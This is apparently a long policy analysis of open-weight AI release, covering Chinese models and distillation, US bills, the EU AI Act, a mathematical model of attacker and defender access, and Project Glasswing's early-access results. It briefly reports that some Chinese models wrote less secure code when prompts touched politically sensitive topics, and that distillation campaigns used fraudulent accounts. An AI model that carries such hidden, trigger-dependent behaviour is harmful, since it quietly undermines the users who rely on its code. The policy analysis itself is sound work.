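On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI published a joint advisory about Chinese AI developers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the agencies assessed that six leading companies had run industrial-scale distillation campaigns against American frontier models, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The House Homeland Security Committee says that developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the models' answers.

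American providers can make distillation harder by verifying their customers' identities and looking for groups of accounts that send suspiciously many similar questions. These checks might slow the development of the next Chinese models, but they would not affect the weights that Chinese laboratories have already published. They could also inconvenience honest customers who send many requests.

The advisory is compatible with CISA's support for open models in 2024, because an official can welcome published weights and still oppose the use of fraudulent accounts to produce them. CISA's specialists saw value in open models for security and argued that the experience of open-source software should guide policy. They were discussing the effects of publishing models in general, while the agencies in 2026 objected to how particular companies had trained theirs. The 2024 specialists' warning about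 undisclosed training data is also a reason for caution with many Chinese models.

A conflict would arise if officials used the advisory to stop American defenders from downloading Chinese models, because a useful model helps a maintainer find flaws regardless of how its developer trained it. A ban might still be justified if the model were unsafe to use or if buying related services rewarded theft, but officials would have to show this separately.

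### The House report

After a seven-month investigation, the House chairmen found in their November report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*, that Chinese open-weight models were already common in the American economy and nearly as good as the best closed models. The highest-ranked American open-weight model was tenth in the most recent independent ranking they reviewed, behind six Chinese ones. Chinese models accounted for 41% of the past year's downloads from the leading website for open models, according to Bot Mutiny.

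Downloads are a poor measure of use. One company may download a model once and serve millions of customers with it, while a researcher may download ten and use none of them for long. The three companies the chairmen examined give a better idea of what firms do with the models:

| Company | Use of Chinese models |
|---|---|
| Airbnb | Customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 interactions a day and a model that summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day |
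| Anysphere | A model from Moonshot AI as the base for Composer 2, the main model in its coding tool Cursor |
| DoorDash | 25 Chinese model families, each costing at least $5,000 in computing and serving |

These cases show why the origin of a model is hard to trace, but the chairmen chose them as illustrations, so they do not establish how common such uses are. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or maintained a commercial agreement with one, and the public learned which model was inside Composer 2 only after an independent developer identified it. Airbnb ran Qwen on service providers' computers in the United States, so it did not have to send customers' messages to China.

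A company that runs a model in the United States is still exposed to problems in the model itself. The chairmen cite independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive topics. They also cite official and industry tests of the latest Zhipu model's ability to write exploits. Zhipu is already on the US Entity List, which restricts what Americans may export to it but does not stop them from downloading its models.

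The chairmen compare Chinese models to Huawei and ZTE telecommunications equipment, which many small American carriers bought despite official warnings because it was cheap and worked. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. DoorDash's evidence only partly supports the comparison. The company said that replacing a model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch models almost immediately for most other uses. The chairmen argue that models are still harder to deal with than equipment because they are harder to trace.

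They also warn that Beijing wants to make foreign companies dependent. Chinese developers are losing a lot of money with state support, and some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Beijing has also reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. But if China stopped publishing new models, Airbnb could keep running its current version of Qwen while it looked for a replacement, though it would miss later improvements.

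The chairmen's 12 recommendations include an American open-weight initiative, systematic tests of Chinese models, and a ban on Chinese-developed models in federal systems and contract work, with a narrow waiver process. They would also bar these models from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. A contractor whose programmers use Cursor might then have to find out whether they have used Composer 2. The chairmen therefore recommend a standard for recording where models come from and an AI bill of materials, similar to component lists for software. Such a list would help only if each supplier knew and disclosed which model it had started from.

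These bans could protect agencies from defects or hidden behaviour in Chinese models, but not from criminals who use the same weights. Some recommendations, such as sharing threat information and strengthening defences, address criminal use more directly. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, told Smalley that the report was important because it explained the risks of failing to compete seriously in cheap open models.

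Restricting the sale of training data could also slow future Chinese models. The chairmen cite a *Forbes* report that American data-labelling companies earn about $500 million a year from Chinese laboratories, though they don't present the figure as confirmed. Such a rule would apply to companies in the United States, which are easier to supervise than anonymous people downloading weights.

### Bills and proposed sanctions

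The No Adversarial AI Act, introduced by Representatives John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, would bar federal agencies from buying or using models from companies tied to the Chinese Communist Party or other foreign adversaries. Agencies could make exceptions only with approval from Congress and the White House budget office, according to MeriTalk. The bill would not directly affect private hospitals or volunteer open-source maintainers.

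Another bill would promote the use of American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The bill could reduce the use of Chinese weights without a ban if the American models were good and cheap enough. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes a legal safe harbour for American developers who publish weights, because Chinese laboratories have become the usual source of models that people can modify and run themselves.

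The administration has considered harsher measures. According to Lawfare, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", and the debate has included making companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Such liability would apply to a cloud company in Virginia, for example, and might affect defenders more than attackers, because a small hospital usually needs someone else to run a large model, while a criminal can rent computers under a false name.

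### The European AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for developers who publish powerful models but does not prohibit publication. It distinguishes AI systems, such as chatbots, from the general-purpose models inside them. The Act exempts open-source systems unless they are high-risk, do something it prohibits, or have to meet its transparency rules, such as telling people they are talking to an AI.

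Developers of general-purpose models must normally prepare technical documentation for the authorities and give information to companies that build on their models. They don't have to do either if they publish the weights, along with information about the model's architecture and use, under a free and open-source licence. They must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data.

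Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a model does not qualify for the exemption if its developer charges for it, or if its licence forbids commercial use or requires users above a certain size to get separate permission. This excludes some models that people call open. Models under the Chinese licences that the House chairmen describe would probably not qualify, because those licences require some large users to negotiate separately.

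Even a qualifying licence does not exempt a model with "systemic risk", which broadly means that its abilities could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A common way to estimate this figure is to multiply the model's parameters by its training tokens (pieces of text), and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is over the threshold, while one with 30 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need about 2.7 × 10²⁴, which is under it.

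The developer can argue that a model above the threshold does not pose a systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing one. This flexibility matters because the amount of computing used to train a model is only a rough guide to its danger. A small model trained specifically to find software flaws could be more useful to an attacker than a larger general one.

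Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and assess and reduce the risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. A developer that publishes weights has to do most of this work before release.

These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Act lets the Commission enforce them from 2 August 2026. Models on the European market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order them to withdraw or recall a model, but recalling open weights would do little more than remove the developer's own download page.

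The Act also applies to foreign developers who offer their models in the EU. Those without the open-source exemption must appoint a representative there whom the authorities can contact. A Chinese laboratory with no European business might still ignore a fine. European companies that adapt its model have lighter duties, because the Commission's guidelines treat a company as the developer of a new model only if it changes the original substantially. The suggested threshold is a third of the computing used to train the original, far more than a bank would need to adapt a model to its own security records.

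### The open-weights letter

In July 2026, while the administration was debating how to respond to Chinese models, American technology companies published a letter called *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Palantir were among the first to sign. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, although most of their models are closed. Security companies such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks also signed, as did the Linux Foundation and DoorDash.

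The signatories argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models to detect and respond to attacks. They say open weights let many teams look for problems, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. This had just happened with the June order, when one government letter disabled two models worldwide. The signatories also want the government to help startups and researchers get computing power, and to address unlawful copying with targeted rules that don't restrict ordinary distillation.

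Some defenders of open weights concede that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. Their comparison with open-source software is less convincing, because outsiders cannot inspect and repair weights the way they can source code.

Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that open-weight models become harder to control as they grow more capable, because nobody can revoke or update published weights, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. The June episode offers some support for his view as well, because Anthropic could block the Amazon researchers' technique for every user of Fable, which would have been impossible if people had already downloaded the weights.

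Commercial interests could explain both positions. Nvidia sells more chips when more organisations run their own models, while Anthropic earns money by selling access to closed models. But OpenAI, which has much the same interest as Anthropic, signed the letter. These motives are a reason to check each company's evidence, though they do not show that its argument is wrong.

### Graded release

Some researchers reject both a general ban on open-weight models and a general exemption for them. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel recommend technical safeguards, new standards and better preparation by society for misuse. They had earlier proposed that developers decide how openly to release each model according to its risks and demonstrated safety.

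A developer could first host the model and give the weights to a few outside testers. It would publish the weights if the tests showed that attackers would gain little beyond what existing models already offered. If the tests showed a large gain, it could keep the model hosted or give access only to approved defenders. This delays publication, which can't be reversed, until after testing, though even good tests may miss abilities that users add later through further training or better tools.

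A commentator in Tech Policy Press calls bans on open models a "terrible idea" but argues that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks. An article in Just Security argues for judging models one by one. It warns that export controls would destroy open access by forcing developers to check every user's identity, and would do little about misuse inside the United States. Another Just Security article argues that shutting down American open-weight development would send universities, startups and foreign governments to Chinese models.

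Graded release has a similar weakness if only one country requires it. An American laboratory might spend three months testing a model with trusted defenders while a Chinese laboratory publishes one that is nearly as capable. Attackers could then download the Chinese model, and delaying the American release further would mainly affect people who needed or preferred an American model.

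## When withholding a model delays attackers and when it delays defenders

Whether delaying a release helps collective defence depends on how quickly attackers and defenders can each get a similar model elsewhere.

### Marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, measure the marginal risk of open models against closed models and older technology such as web search. If a criminal needs ten days to find and exploit a flaw in the picture library with existing tools, and nine days with a newly published model, only the day saved counts towards the model's marginal risk.

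Kapoor and colleagues' framework has six steps. An analyst names the threat and the likely attackers, then describes the risk and the defences that exist without open models. Next the analyst looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, asks how easily people could defend against the added risk, and states the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Those six could not show that open models had increased the danger, though they were not necessarily wrong.

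In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to automated flaw-finding and judged the marginal risk to be low. Attackers already had fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs until it crashes, and the researchers knew of no evidence that criminals were succeeding with open models. Closed models were not clearly safer, since defenders also look for flaws and a provider cannot easily tell who is asking. The researchers assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that stronger models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. Models can now turn a published patch into an exploit within hours, which casts doubt on the last assumption. A badly aimed restriction could also take away the defenders' better access.

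A marginal-risk estimate is not enough to decide whether to publish a model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not account for the benefits of release or for what people lose if a laboratory withholds the weights.

The result also depends on what the analyst compares the new model with. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI compared its gpt-oss models with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba as well as with closed models. But according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations do not systematically compare models with what is already available.

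Comparing each model only with its predecessors can hide a growing danger. If ten successive releases each make attacks 5% easier than the last, every step looks small, but together they make attacks 63% easier. Bengio and colleagues called this a "boiling frog" scenario in the January 2025 edition of their report. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that the problem is worse for open weights, because a provider can withdraw a hosted model that turns out to be too dangerous, but not weights it has released. An analyst could reduce the problem by also comparing every release with a fixed baseline, such as what people can do with web search alone.

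### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

Researchers studied a similar question about software flaws long before AI could find them. In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008), Arora, Telang and Xu analysed how long a vendor should have to write a patch before a coordinator publishes the flaw. They found that the best deadline falls between immediate publication and indefinite secrecy.

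Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Oracle's Gambit* that such a deadline helps defenders only if attackers do not already know the flaw, the vendor patches it before attackers rediscover it, and users have time to update before attackers turn the patch into an exploit. AI has made all three conditions less likely to hold.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, extend the question to AI research. They ask whether attackers and defenders would have obtained the knowledge anyway, and whether each could use it. For defenders, they also ask whether a fix exists and how easily it can be distributed. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders by these criteria, because a vendor can usually write a patch within weeks and send it to everyone. Flaws in locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's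 master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole master-key system.

Publication makes the biggest difference to people who can use the knowledge but could not have produced it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Goldilocks zone" of capability. For model weights, the zone includes organisations that can run a large model but cannot afford to train one. A criminal group and a regional hospital network could both be in it.

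Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more to promote misuse than to prevent it in a significant fraction of cases. Their main reason was that people often use AI to exploit social habits that are hard to change, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. This reason applies less to models that find software flaws, because people can patch software, although attackers can use the same models to look for more flaws.

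### Commey's groups and release policies

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, puts these considerations into a mathematical model. A laboratory has trained an AI model that could help both attackers and defenders, and must decide how to release it. The decision affects three groups:

- Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and rich criminal groups, can steal weights, copy a hosted model through distillation, buy access through intermediaries or use a foreign model.
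- Opportunistic attackers have few of these options and mostly use whatever is easy to get.
- Defenders are the many separate maintainers and organisations that protect software.

The laboratory can choose among four policies:

- Under controlled access, it hosts the model or admits only approved users.
- With a defender-first window, it gives selected defenders the model early and publishes the weights later.
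- With safeguarded open weights, it publishes at once and includes default safeguards.
- With minimally restricted open weights, it publishes at once with few safeguards.

Controlled access delays people without approval until they find a substitute that is good enough for their purpose. A substitute that works for finding flaws may be useless for breaking into a network or deploying patches. Substitutes also need not be equally capable AI models. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, tested a tiny model on a program with nine planted flaws. It found all nine when combined with hand-made detection rules, a collection of exploits and a crash checker, but produced no confirmed crashes without the hand-made parts. A skilled attacker might therefore build a substitute around a weak model, but an opportunist probably could not.

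Commey gives each group a rate, λ, at which it finds substitutes. A group's chance of finding one in the next short period doesn't depend on how long it has already waited, and its average wait is 1/λ. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of 1.05 and 1.43 years. If a group has several independent routes to a substitute, their rates add up, so an attacker with a rate of 0.25 for theft and 0.70 for foreign releases would have a total rate of 0.95.

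The group with the higher rate is more likely to find a substitute first, but not certain to. With these values, sophisticated attackers do so in 0.95/(0.95 + 0.70), or about 58%, of cases.

### How much access each group loses

Commey measures the effect of a restriction by adding up the time each group has access, counting earlier access more heavily. With a discount rate ρ of 0.35, access a year from now counts about 70% as much as access today.

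Suppose a group finds a substitute at time T and keeps it. Its discounted access is the area under the curve e^(−ρt) from T onwards, which is e^(−ρT)/ρ. Since T is random, the next step is to average e^(−ρT) over all possible waits. The probability density of waiting exactly T is λe^(−λT), and multiplying the two and adding up over every T gives λ/(λ + ρ). The expected discounted access is therefore:

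A = λ / [ρ(λ + ρ)]

The formula gives about 2.09 years for sophisticated attackers, or 0.95/(0.35 × 1.30), and about 1.90 years for defenders, or 0.70/(0.35 × 1.05). Restriction therefore gives attackers more access time than defenders, and under this formula it does so whenever attackers find substitutes faster.

Restriction still delays attackers. If the laboratory published the weights immediately, attackers and defenders would each have 1/0.35, or about 2.86, discounted years of access. Restriction reduces this by 0.77 years for attackers and 0.95 for defenders.

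Rules on using foreign models can widen the gap between criminals' and defenders' access. Suppose a ban on Chinese models halved the rate at which law-abiding defenders found substitutes, from 0.70 to 0.35. Their discounted access would fall from 1.90 to 1.43 years, while criminals who ignored the ban would still have 2.09 years.

A policymaker may care more about who has the capability by a certain date. The chance that a group still has no substitute after one year is e^(−λ), which is about 0.39 for sophisticated attackers (λ = 0.95) and about 0.50 for defenders (λ = 0.70). Immediate release gives access to everyone who would otherwise still be waiting, so if the model is equally useful to both groups, release adds about 0.39 units of capability to attackers and 0.50 to defenders.

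These results rely on strong simplifications. Commey assumes that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently, but when a Chinese laboratory publishes strong weights, both can download them on the same day. Defenders would then lag only if they lacked computers, skills or permission to use the weights. The chance of finding a substitute probably also rises over time, as other laboratories catch up.

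It is debatable whether a laboratory should count other laboratories' releases. Commey includes them in the attackers' rate. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that researchers should not excuse publishing something because somebody else soon would, and should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. If every laboratory releases its models because it assumes the others will, substitutes become common. Shevlane and Dafoe's rule therefore suits an industry or a group of governments that can act together. A government that can't influence Chinese laboratories has more reason to take their releases as given.

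Restricting a model can also make attackers harder to see. Vinicius Santana Gomes argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) that restricting open weights without a well-governed alternative may reduce visibility more than it reduces risk.

### When release helps attackers more

Commey gives several examples in which release is less attractive. In one, defenders find substitutes at a rate of 1.5 a year and sophisticated attackers at 0.2, perhaps because most defenders can get approved access to a similar hosted model. After a year, release has added 0.82 units of capability to attackers, 3.7 times the 0.22 it has added to defenders.

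Release can help attackers more than defenders even when attackers find substitutes faster. If the attackers' rate is 2 and the defenders' is 0.5, but the model is five times as useful for attack, release adds 0.68 units to attackers and 0.61 to defenders. With the illustrative rates of 0.95 for attackers and 0.70 for defenders, attackers gain more after a year if the model is at least 1.29 times as useful to them.

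Opportunistic attackers can matter more than either of these effects. They have almost no substitutes for the model, so releasing it gives them nearly its full benefit. One opportunist may do little damage, but publishing the weights could create thousands of them.

The main argument for including safeguards that experts can remove is that a refusal that only briefly delays a state hacker may still stop a less skilled opportunist. In Commey's illustrative case, default safeguards prevent 62% of opportunistic misuse but make the model 13% less useful to defenders. Whether they are worthwhile depends on how much harm opportunists would do and how much useful work the safeguards block.

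Commey compares policies by adding up the discounted benefits of access and subtracting the harm from attacks. Open weights also incur a one-time penalty because nobody can recall them. In a simplified version, harm rises in proportion to the attackers' capability, and there is at most one rate of substitution at which release becomes better than control.

Suppose permanent access would let sophisticated attackers do 100 units of harm. If they would never find a substitute, control would be 60 units better than release, counting all effects, including lost benefits and opportunistic misuse. If they instead find substitutes at rate λ, they have access for a share λ/(λ + ρ) of the discounted time, where ρ is the discount rate. At λ = 0.95 that share is 73%, so 73 units of harm would happen even under control. This is more than control's 60-unit advantage, so release is better.

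In general, if control's advantage without substitutes is a fraction θ of the harm from permanent access, release becomes better once the attackers' rate exceeds:

λ* = ρθ / (1 − θ)

With θ = 0.6, the threshold is 0.525 a year, or an average wait of 1.9 years. With θ = 0.8, the threshold is 1.4 a year, so control would be better at the illustrative rate of 0.95. If opportunistic misuse is so severe that θ is 1 or more, control is better however fast sophisticated attackers find substitutes. If the benefits of release are so large that θ is zero or negative, release is at least as good even when those attackers have no substitute.

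More defenders can lower the threshold if their work adds protection for others. A second maintainer may know a codebase, language or type of system that the first does not. Ten companies scanning the same library with the same prompts add much less protection.

A government may also worry about a state that already has an equally good model. Withholding another model does not reduce that state's capability, but it may leave defenders with worse tools. Restriction is then justified only if the opportunistic misuse and permanent losses it prevents outweigh the defensive and other benefits it gives up.

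### How likely a defender-first window is to work

Early access helps selected defenders only once they have used the model to put some protection in place. An early-access window works, in Commey's sense, if they do this before attackers find a substitute and before the laboratory publishes the weights. Project Glasswing's early access, for example, doesn't by itself show that its partners' repairs reached users in time.

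Let defenders deploy protection at a rate μ, and let the window last for τ years. The probability density of deployment at time t is μe^(−μt). The chance that attackers still have no substitute at that time is e^(−λt), where λ is the attackers' rate. Multiplying the two and adding up from the start of the window to τ gives the probability of success:

μ/(μ + λ) × [1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)]

The first part is the chance that defenders beat attackers if they have unlimited time. The second is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes. Commey's illustrative deployment rate is 2.5 a year, or nearly five months on average. The table also includes one of Commey's counterexamples, with slow defenders and quick attackers.

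| Length of window | Deployment rate 2.5, attackers' rate 0.95 | Deployment rate 0.5, attackers' rate 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| One year | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| Unlimited | 0.72 | 0.11 |

In the illustrative case, extending a three-month window to a year makes success much more likely, but extending it further hardly helps. In the counterexample, no window is long enough, so defenders would have to deploy patches faster, perhaps with money for patch writers or help for hospitals that cannot update quickly.

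The formula describes one typical deployment, so it ignores slower ones, such as the tax office in the earlier example. It also leaves out faulty patches and the possibility that selected defenders leak the model. Commey recommends tying windows to both dates and results, such as tested patches and the number of open-source components covered.

### A more favourable model of windows

Landolt and colleagues find stronger support for defender-first windows. In their model, both sides take weekly turns and each attempt has a fixed chance of success. Attackers have to find a flaw and write an exploit, or study a published patch. Defenders have to find the flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and then wait for users to install it.

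By their estimates for Mythos, an attacker needs about seven weeks on average to find a flaw and write an exploit, while a defender needs about ten to ship a patch. If the attacker has only the older Claude Opus 4.6, the exploit takes about twelve weeks, so the defender usually ships first. Users then need nine more weeks to install the patch fully.

This weakens the case for giving everyone the same model at once. In the calculation, moving both sides from GPT-4o to Mythos raised attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 a week and hardly improved the overall outcome for defenders. Defenders may gain more access from a release, as in Commey's example, and still be too slow to benefit from it. Commey also added delays between publication and effective use. With the other inputs at their illustrative values, immediate safeguarded release beat a window only when defenders put the weights to use sooner than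 sophisticated attackers.

Landolt and colleagues calculate that the best window for the move from Opus 4.6 to Mythos is 24 weeks when there are two flaws to repair and about 12 weeks when there is one. Having some window was better than having none in 80% to 95% of their simulations, depending on which two models they compared. But the success rates are guesses by GPT-5.1, which the researchers asked to play five kinds of security expert and estimate the rates from test results. The best length also depends on an assumed cost of delay.

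The biggest difference from Commey's model is the assumption that attackers stay one generation behind until the window ends, because they can't steal the new model or download an equally good one. Commey's formula shows how much this assumption matters. With a deployment rate of 2.5, a 24-week window has a 0.68 probability of success if attackers cannot get a substitute. The probability falls to 0.58 if they get one at a rate of 0.95, and to 0.37 at a rate of 4.

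A laboratory may withhold a model for a shorter or longer time than is best for society. Landolt and colleagues warn that it may publish too early because it bears the losses from delay itself. Commey points out that it could also restrict access for too long because it profits from keeping customers on a hosted model. Other laboratories may publish too freely to undercut a competitor if most of the harm from misuse falls on other people.

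### Which policy does best

Commey also compared the four policies in a fuller version of the model, where a large gap between attackers and defenders causes disproportionately more harm than a small one. With the illustrative values, a defender-first window of 1.72 years did best. Commey does not recommend this length because it is close to the two-year maximum in the calculation.

Commey tested how much the ranking depended on the inputs by trying 2,048 combinations of values for 13 of the inputs, spaced evenly across chosen ranges, and then repeated the test with wider ranges. Welfare in the table is in arbitrary units, and less negative values are better.

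| Policy | Welfare with illustrative values | Best in this share of combinations | Best with wider ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | −1.112 | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-first window | −1.067 | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | −1.955 | 6.8% | 10.6% |

The shares can't be read as probabilities, such as a 43.6% chance that safeguarded open weights are best, because Commey gave all combinations equal weight and chose the ranges to illustrate the arguments. Probabilities would require evidence of how likely each combination is in the real world. The results also depend on the ranges. Controlled access was best in 32.3% of combinations with the wider ranges and 7.7% with the narrower ones. The discount rate and several other inputs stayed fixed. A window came first in 642 combinations, but in 118 of them its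 lead was tiny, at less than 0.01 units.

The scan is more useful for showing what changes the ranking. Controlled access was best in 2.5% of combinations when opportunistic misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2% when it was in the highest. Its share fell from 25.3% to 12.9% as sophisticated attackers found substitutes faster. The share for safeguarded open weights rose from 26.8% to 60.4% as the protection added by each extra defender increased.

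Other inputs also mattered, and may have mattered more than the speed of substitution. As the benefits of openness grew, including privacy, competition and local control, controlled access fell from 31.5% to 6.5%. It also became less attractive when Commey increased the possible damage from a disaster at the provider, such as a break-in or a sudden loss of service for everyone. The June order against Fable and Mythos was a mild example of such a loss of service.

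With the other inputs at their illustrative values, the best policy depends on the level of misuse and on whether sophisticated attackers have good substitutes for the model. If opportunistic misuse is very low, safeguards have little to prevent, and minimally restricted weights do best. At moderate levels of misuse, safeguarded weights are better, especially if sophisticated attackers have good substitutes. If misuse is higher, a window can postpone the harm while selected defenders prepare. Controlled access does best when misuse is severe and sophisticated attackers would struggle to find a substitute.

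### What nobody has measured

Commey lists six quantities that the model needs and that nobody has measured:

1. How long sophisticated attackers take to find an adequate substitute by any route.
2. How long different defenders take to find one that they can legally use, and what it costs them.
3. How long defenders take to turn access to a model into tested, working protection.
4. How many attackers only public release would enable, and how much harm they would do.
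5. How much protection extra defenders add, and how the cost of turning a model's abilities into protection compares with the cost of turning them into attacks.
6. How often providers' safeguards block legitimate security work, how long an exception takes, and whether defenders can keep sensitive data on their own systems.

Common statistics about AI models do not show how long withholding a model delays attackers or defenders. Researchers can measure how many months open-weight models lag behind closed ones on a test, but a criminal may steal the closed model before an open one catches up, and a hospital may take much longer to start using the open one.

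Some of the missing figures would be fairly easy to collect. A laboratory that runs a defender-first window knows when each partner received the model and could ask when that partner's fixes reached users. Providers could count how often they refuse requests from verified defenders and how long they take to reverse a mistaken refusal. How long attackers have to wait is much harder to observe. Commey therefore suggests that laboratories review a release decision when a foreign competitor publishes new weights, when running a model becomes much cheaper, or when selected defenders fail to deploy the protection they promised.

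## What happened when selected defenders got a model early

Project Glasswing put the idea of a defender-first window into practice. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, so that they could look for flaws in their own and open-source software before attackers had a comparable model. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, November 2026) used public records of software flaws to compare companies that had the model with companies that did not.

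### Who could use Mythos Preview

Eleven organisations joined Anthropic at the launch: Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, the chip makers Nvidia and Broadcom, the network and security companies Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access, but Anthropic did not name them. Many partners had by then been using the model for several weeks. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits for the model. It also donated $2.5 million to Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026).

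Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public because nobody had safeguards strong enough to stop attackers from misusing it. In Anthropic's tests, the model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It had also found a flaw that automated tests had missed despite running the affected line of video-processing code five million times.

Companies controlled from China or Russia could not join, because Anthropic already barred them from all its models. Independent researchers, who earn rewards called bug bounties for reporting flaws in other companies' software, did not get access either.

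In late April the White House opposed a plan to extend Mythos access to 120 companies, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). Officials reportedly worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "compute is not a constraint", as quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

About five weeks later, on 2 June, Anthropic added roughly 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) also predicts that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers, far more than the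 two hundred partners, would probably need the most advanced tools.

ENISA was to be the first European Union agency with access to Mythos, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reports that the terms were still under negotiation, including how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems. In October Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into one tier of a larger programme for security professionals whose identity and work it has checked.

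### How the comparison works

Mosk uses a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose a company with the model published 30 flaws a month before the launch and 72 a month afterwards, while a company without it went from 5 to 6. The first company's number rose by 140%, but some of that increase might have happened anyway. The second company's number rose by 20%, so a reasonable guess is that the first would have reached 36 without the model. It published 72, so the estimate is that the model doubled the number.

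The guess depends on the assumption that both companies would have grown at the same rate if neither had the model. Nobody can observe how the first company would have grown without it, but a researcher can check whether the two were growing at similar rates beforehand, and whether the method wrongly finds an effect on a date when nothing happened. Mosk ran both checks and found no significant difference in the months before early access began, and no effect from a pretend launch in April 2025.

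The group with access consists of Anthropic, its eleven launch partners and IBM, which joined in May. The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, including Huawei, Lenovo and several makers of home routers, chosen because none could join at any point. Mosk also tried adding Russian firms, but they contributed only ten flaws and left the result unchanged. The main comparison runs from October 2025 to September 2026, six months on either side of the launch.

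As a check, Mosk compared the same 13 organisations with 26 large firms from outside China, such as Adobe, Intel and Oracle. This comparison stops in May 2026 because some of the 26 may have joined Glasswing in June.

Most of the data come from CVE records, which list the affected product, the publication date and often the finder. Mosk added flaws that appear only in China's national database, and took the dates of attacks from catalogues of exploited flaws kept by CISA and the security company VulnCheck.

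### More disclosures, and no visible slowdown in repair

Disclosures by the organisations with access rose by about 120% relative to those by the Chinese firms, or roughly 36 extra flaws a month per organisation.

| Type of flaw | Monthly average per organisation before the launch | Estimated increase |
|---|---|---|
| All | 29 | 120% |
| High-impact (above-median potential damage) | 14 | 150% |
| Usable over a network without an account | 5 | 110% |
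| Memory errors, which AI finds most easily | 8 | 90% |
| Complex weaknesses that no automatic test can confirm | 16 | 105% |

The extra flaws therefore included more than trivial bugs and the memory errors that a crash can confirm. They also don't appear to be old reports that companies had held back. The typical delay between reserving a CVE number and publishing the record fell from 75 days to 22, and the number of flaws that had waited more than three months did not rise. Finds credited to the companies' own staff rose from about 4 a month per organisation to 32.

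The increase varied widely between organisations. Microsoft averaged about 100 published flaws a month before the launch and 592 a month from June to September, while Google's average rose from 70 to 671. CrowdStrike published almost none in either period. The 120% estimate gives each organisation similar weight. Giving more weight to the biggest publishers raises it to about 210%.

The research group Epoch AI (2026) found a similar surge when it separately counted the high- and critical-severity flaws published by 21 software and hardware makers and open-source projects. The total was around 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July, while the monthly record before the Mythos announcement was about 490. Epoch's list overlaps heavily with the Glasswing partners and has no comparison group, so the count confirms the size of the surge but not its cause. Epoch notes that growing interest in looking for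 bugs may explain part of it.

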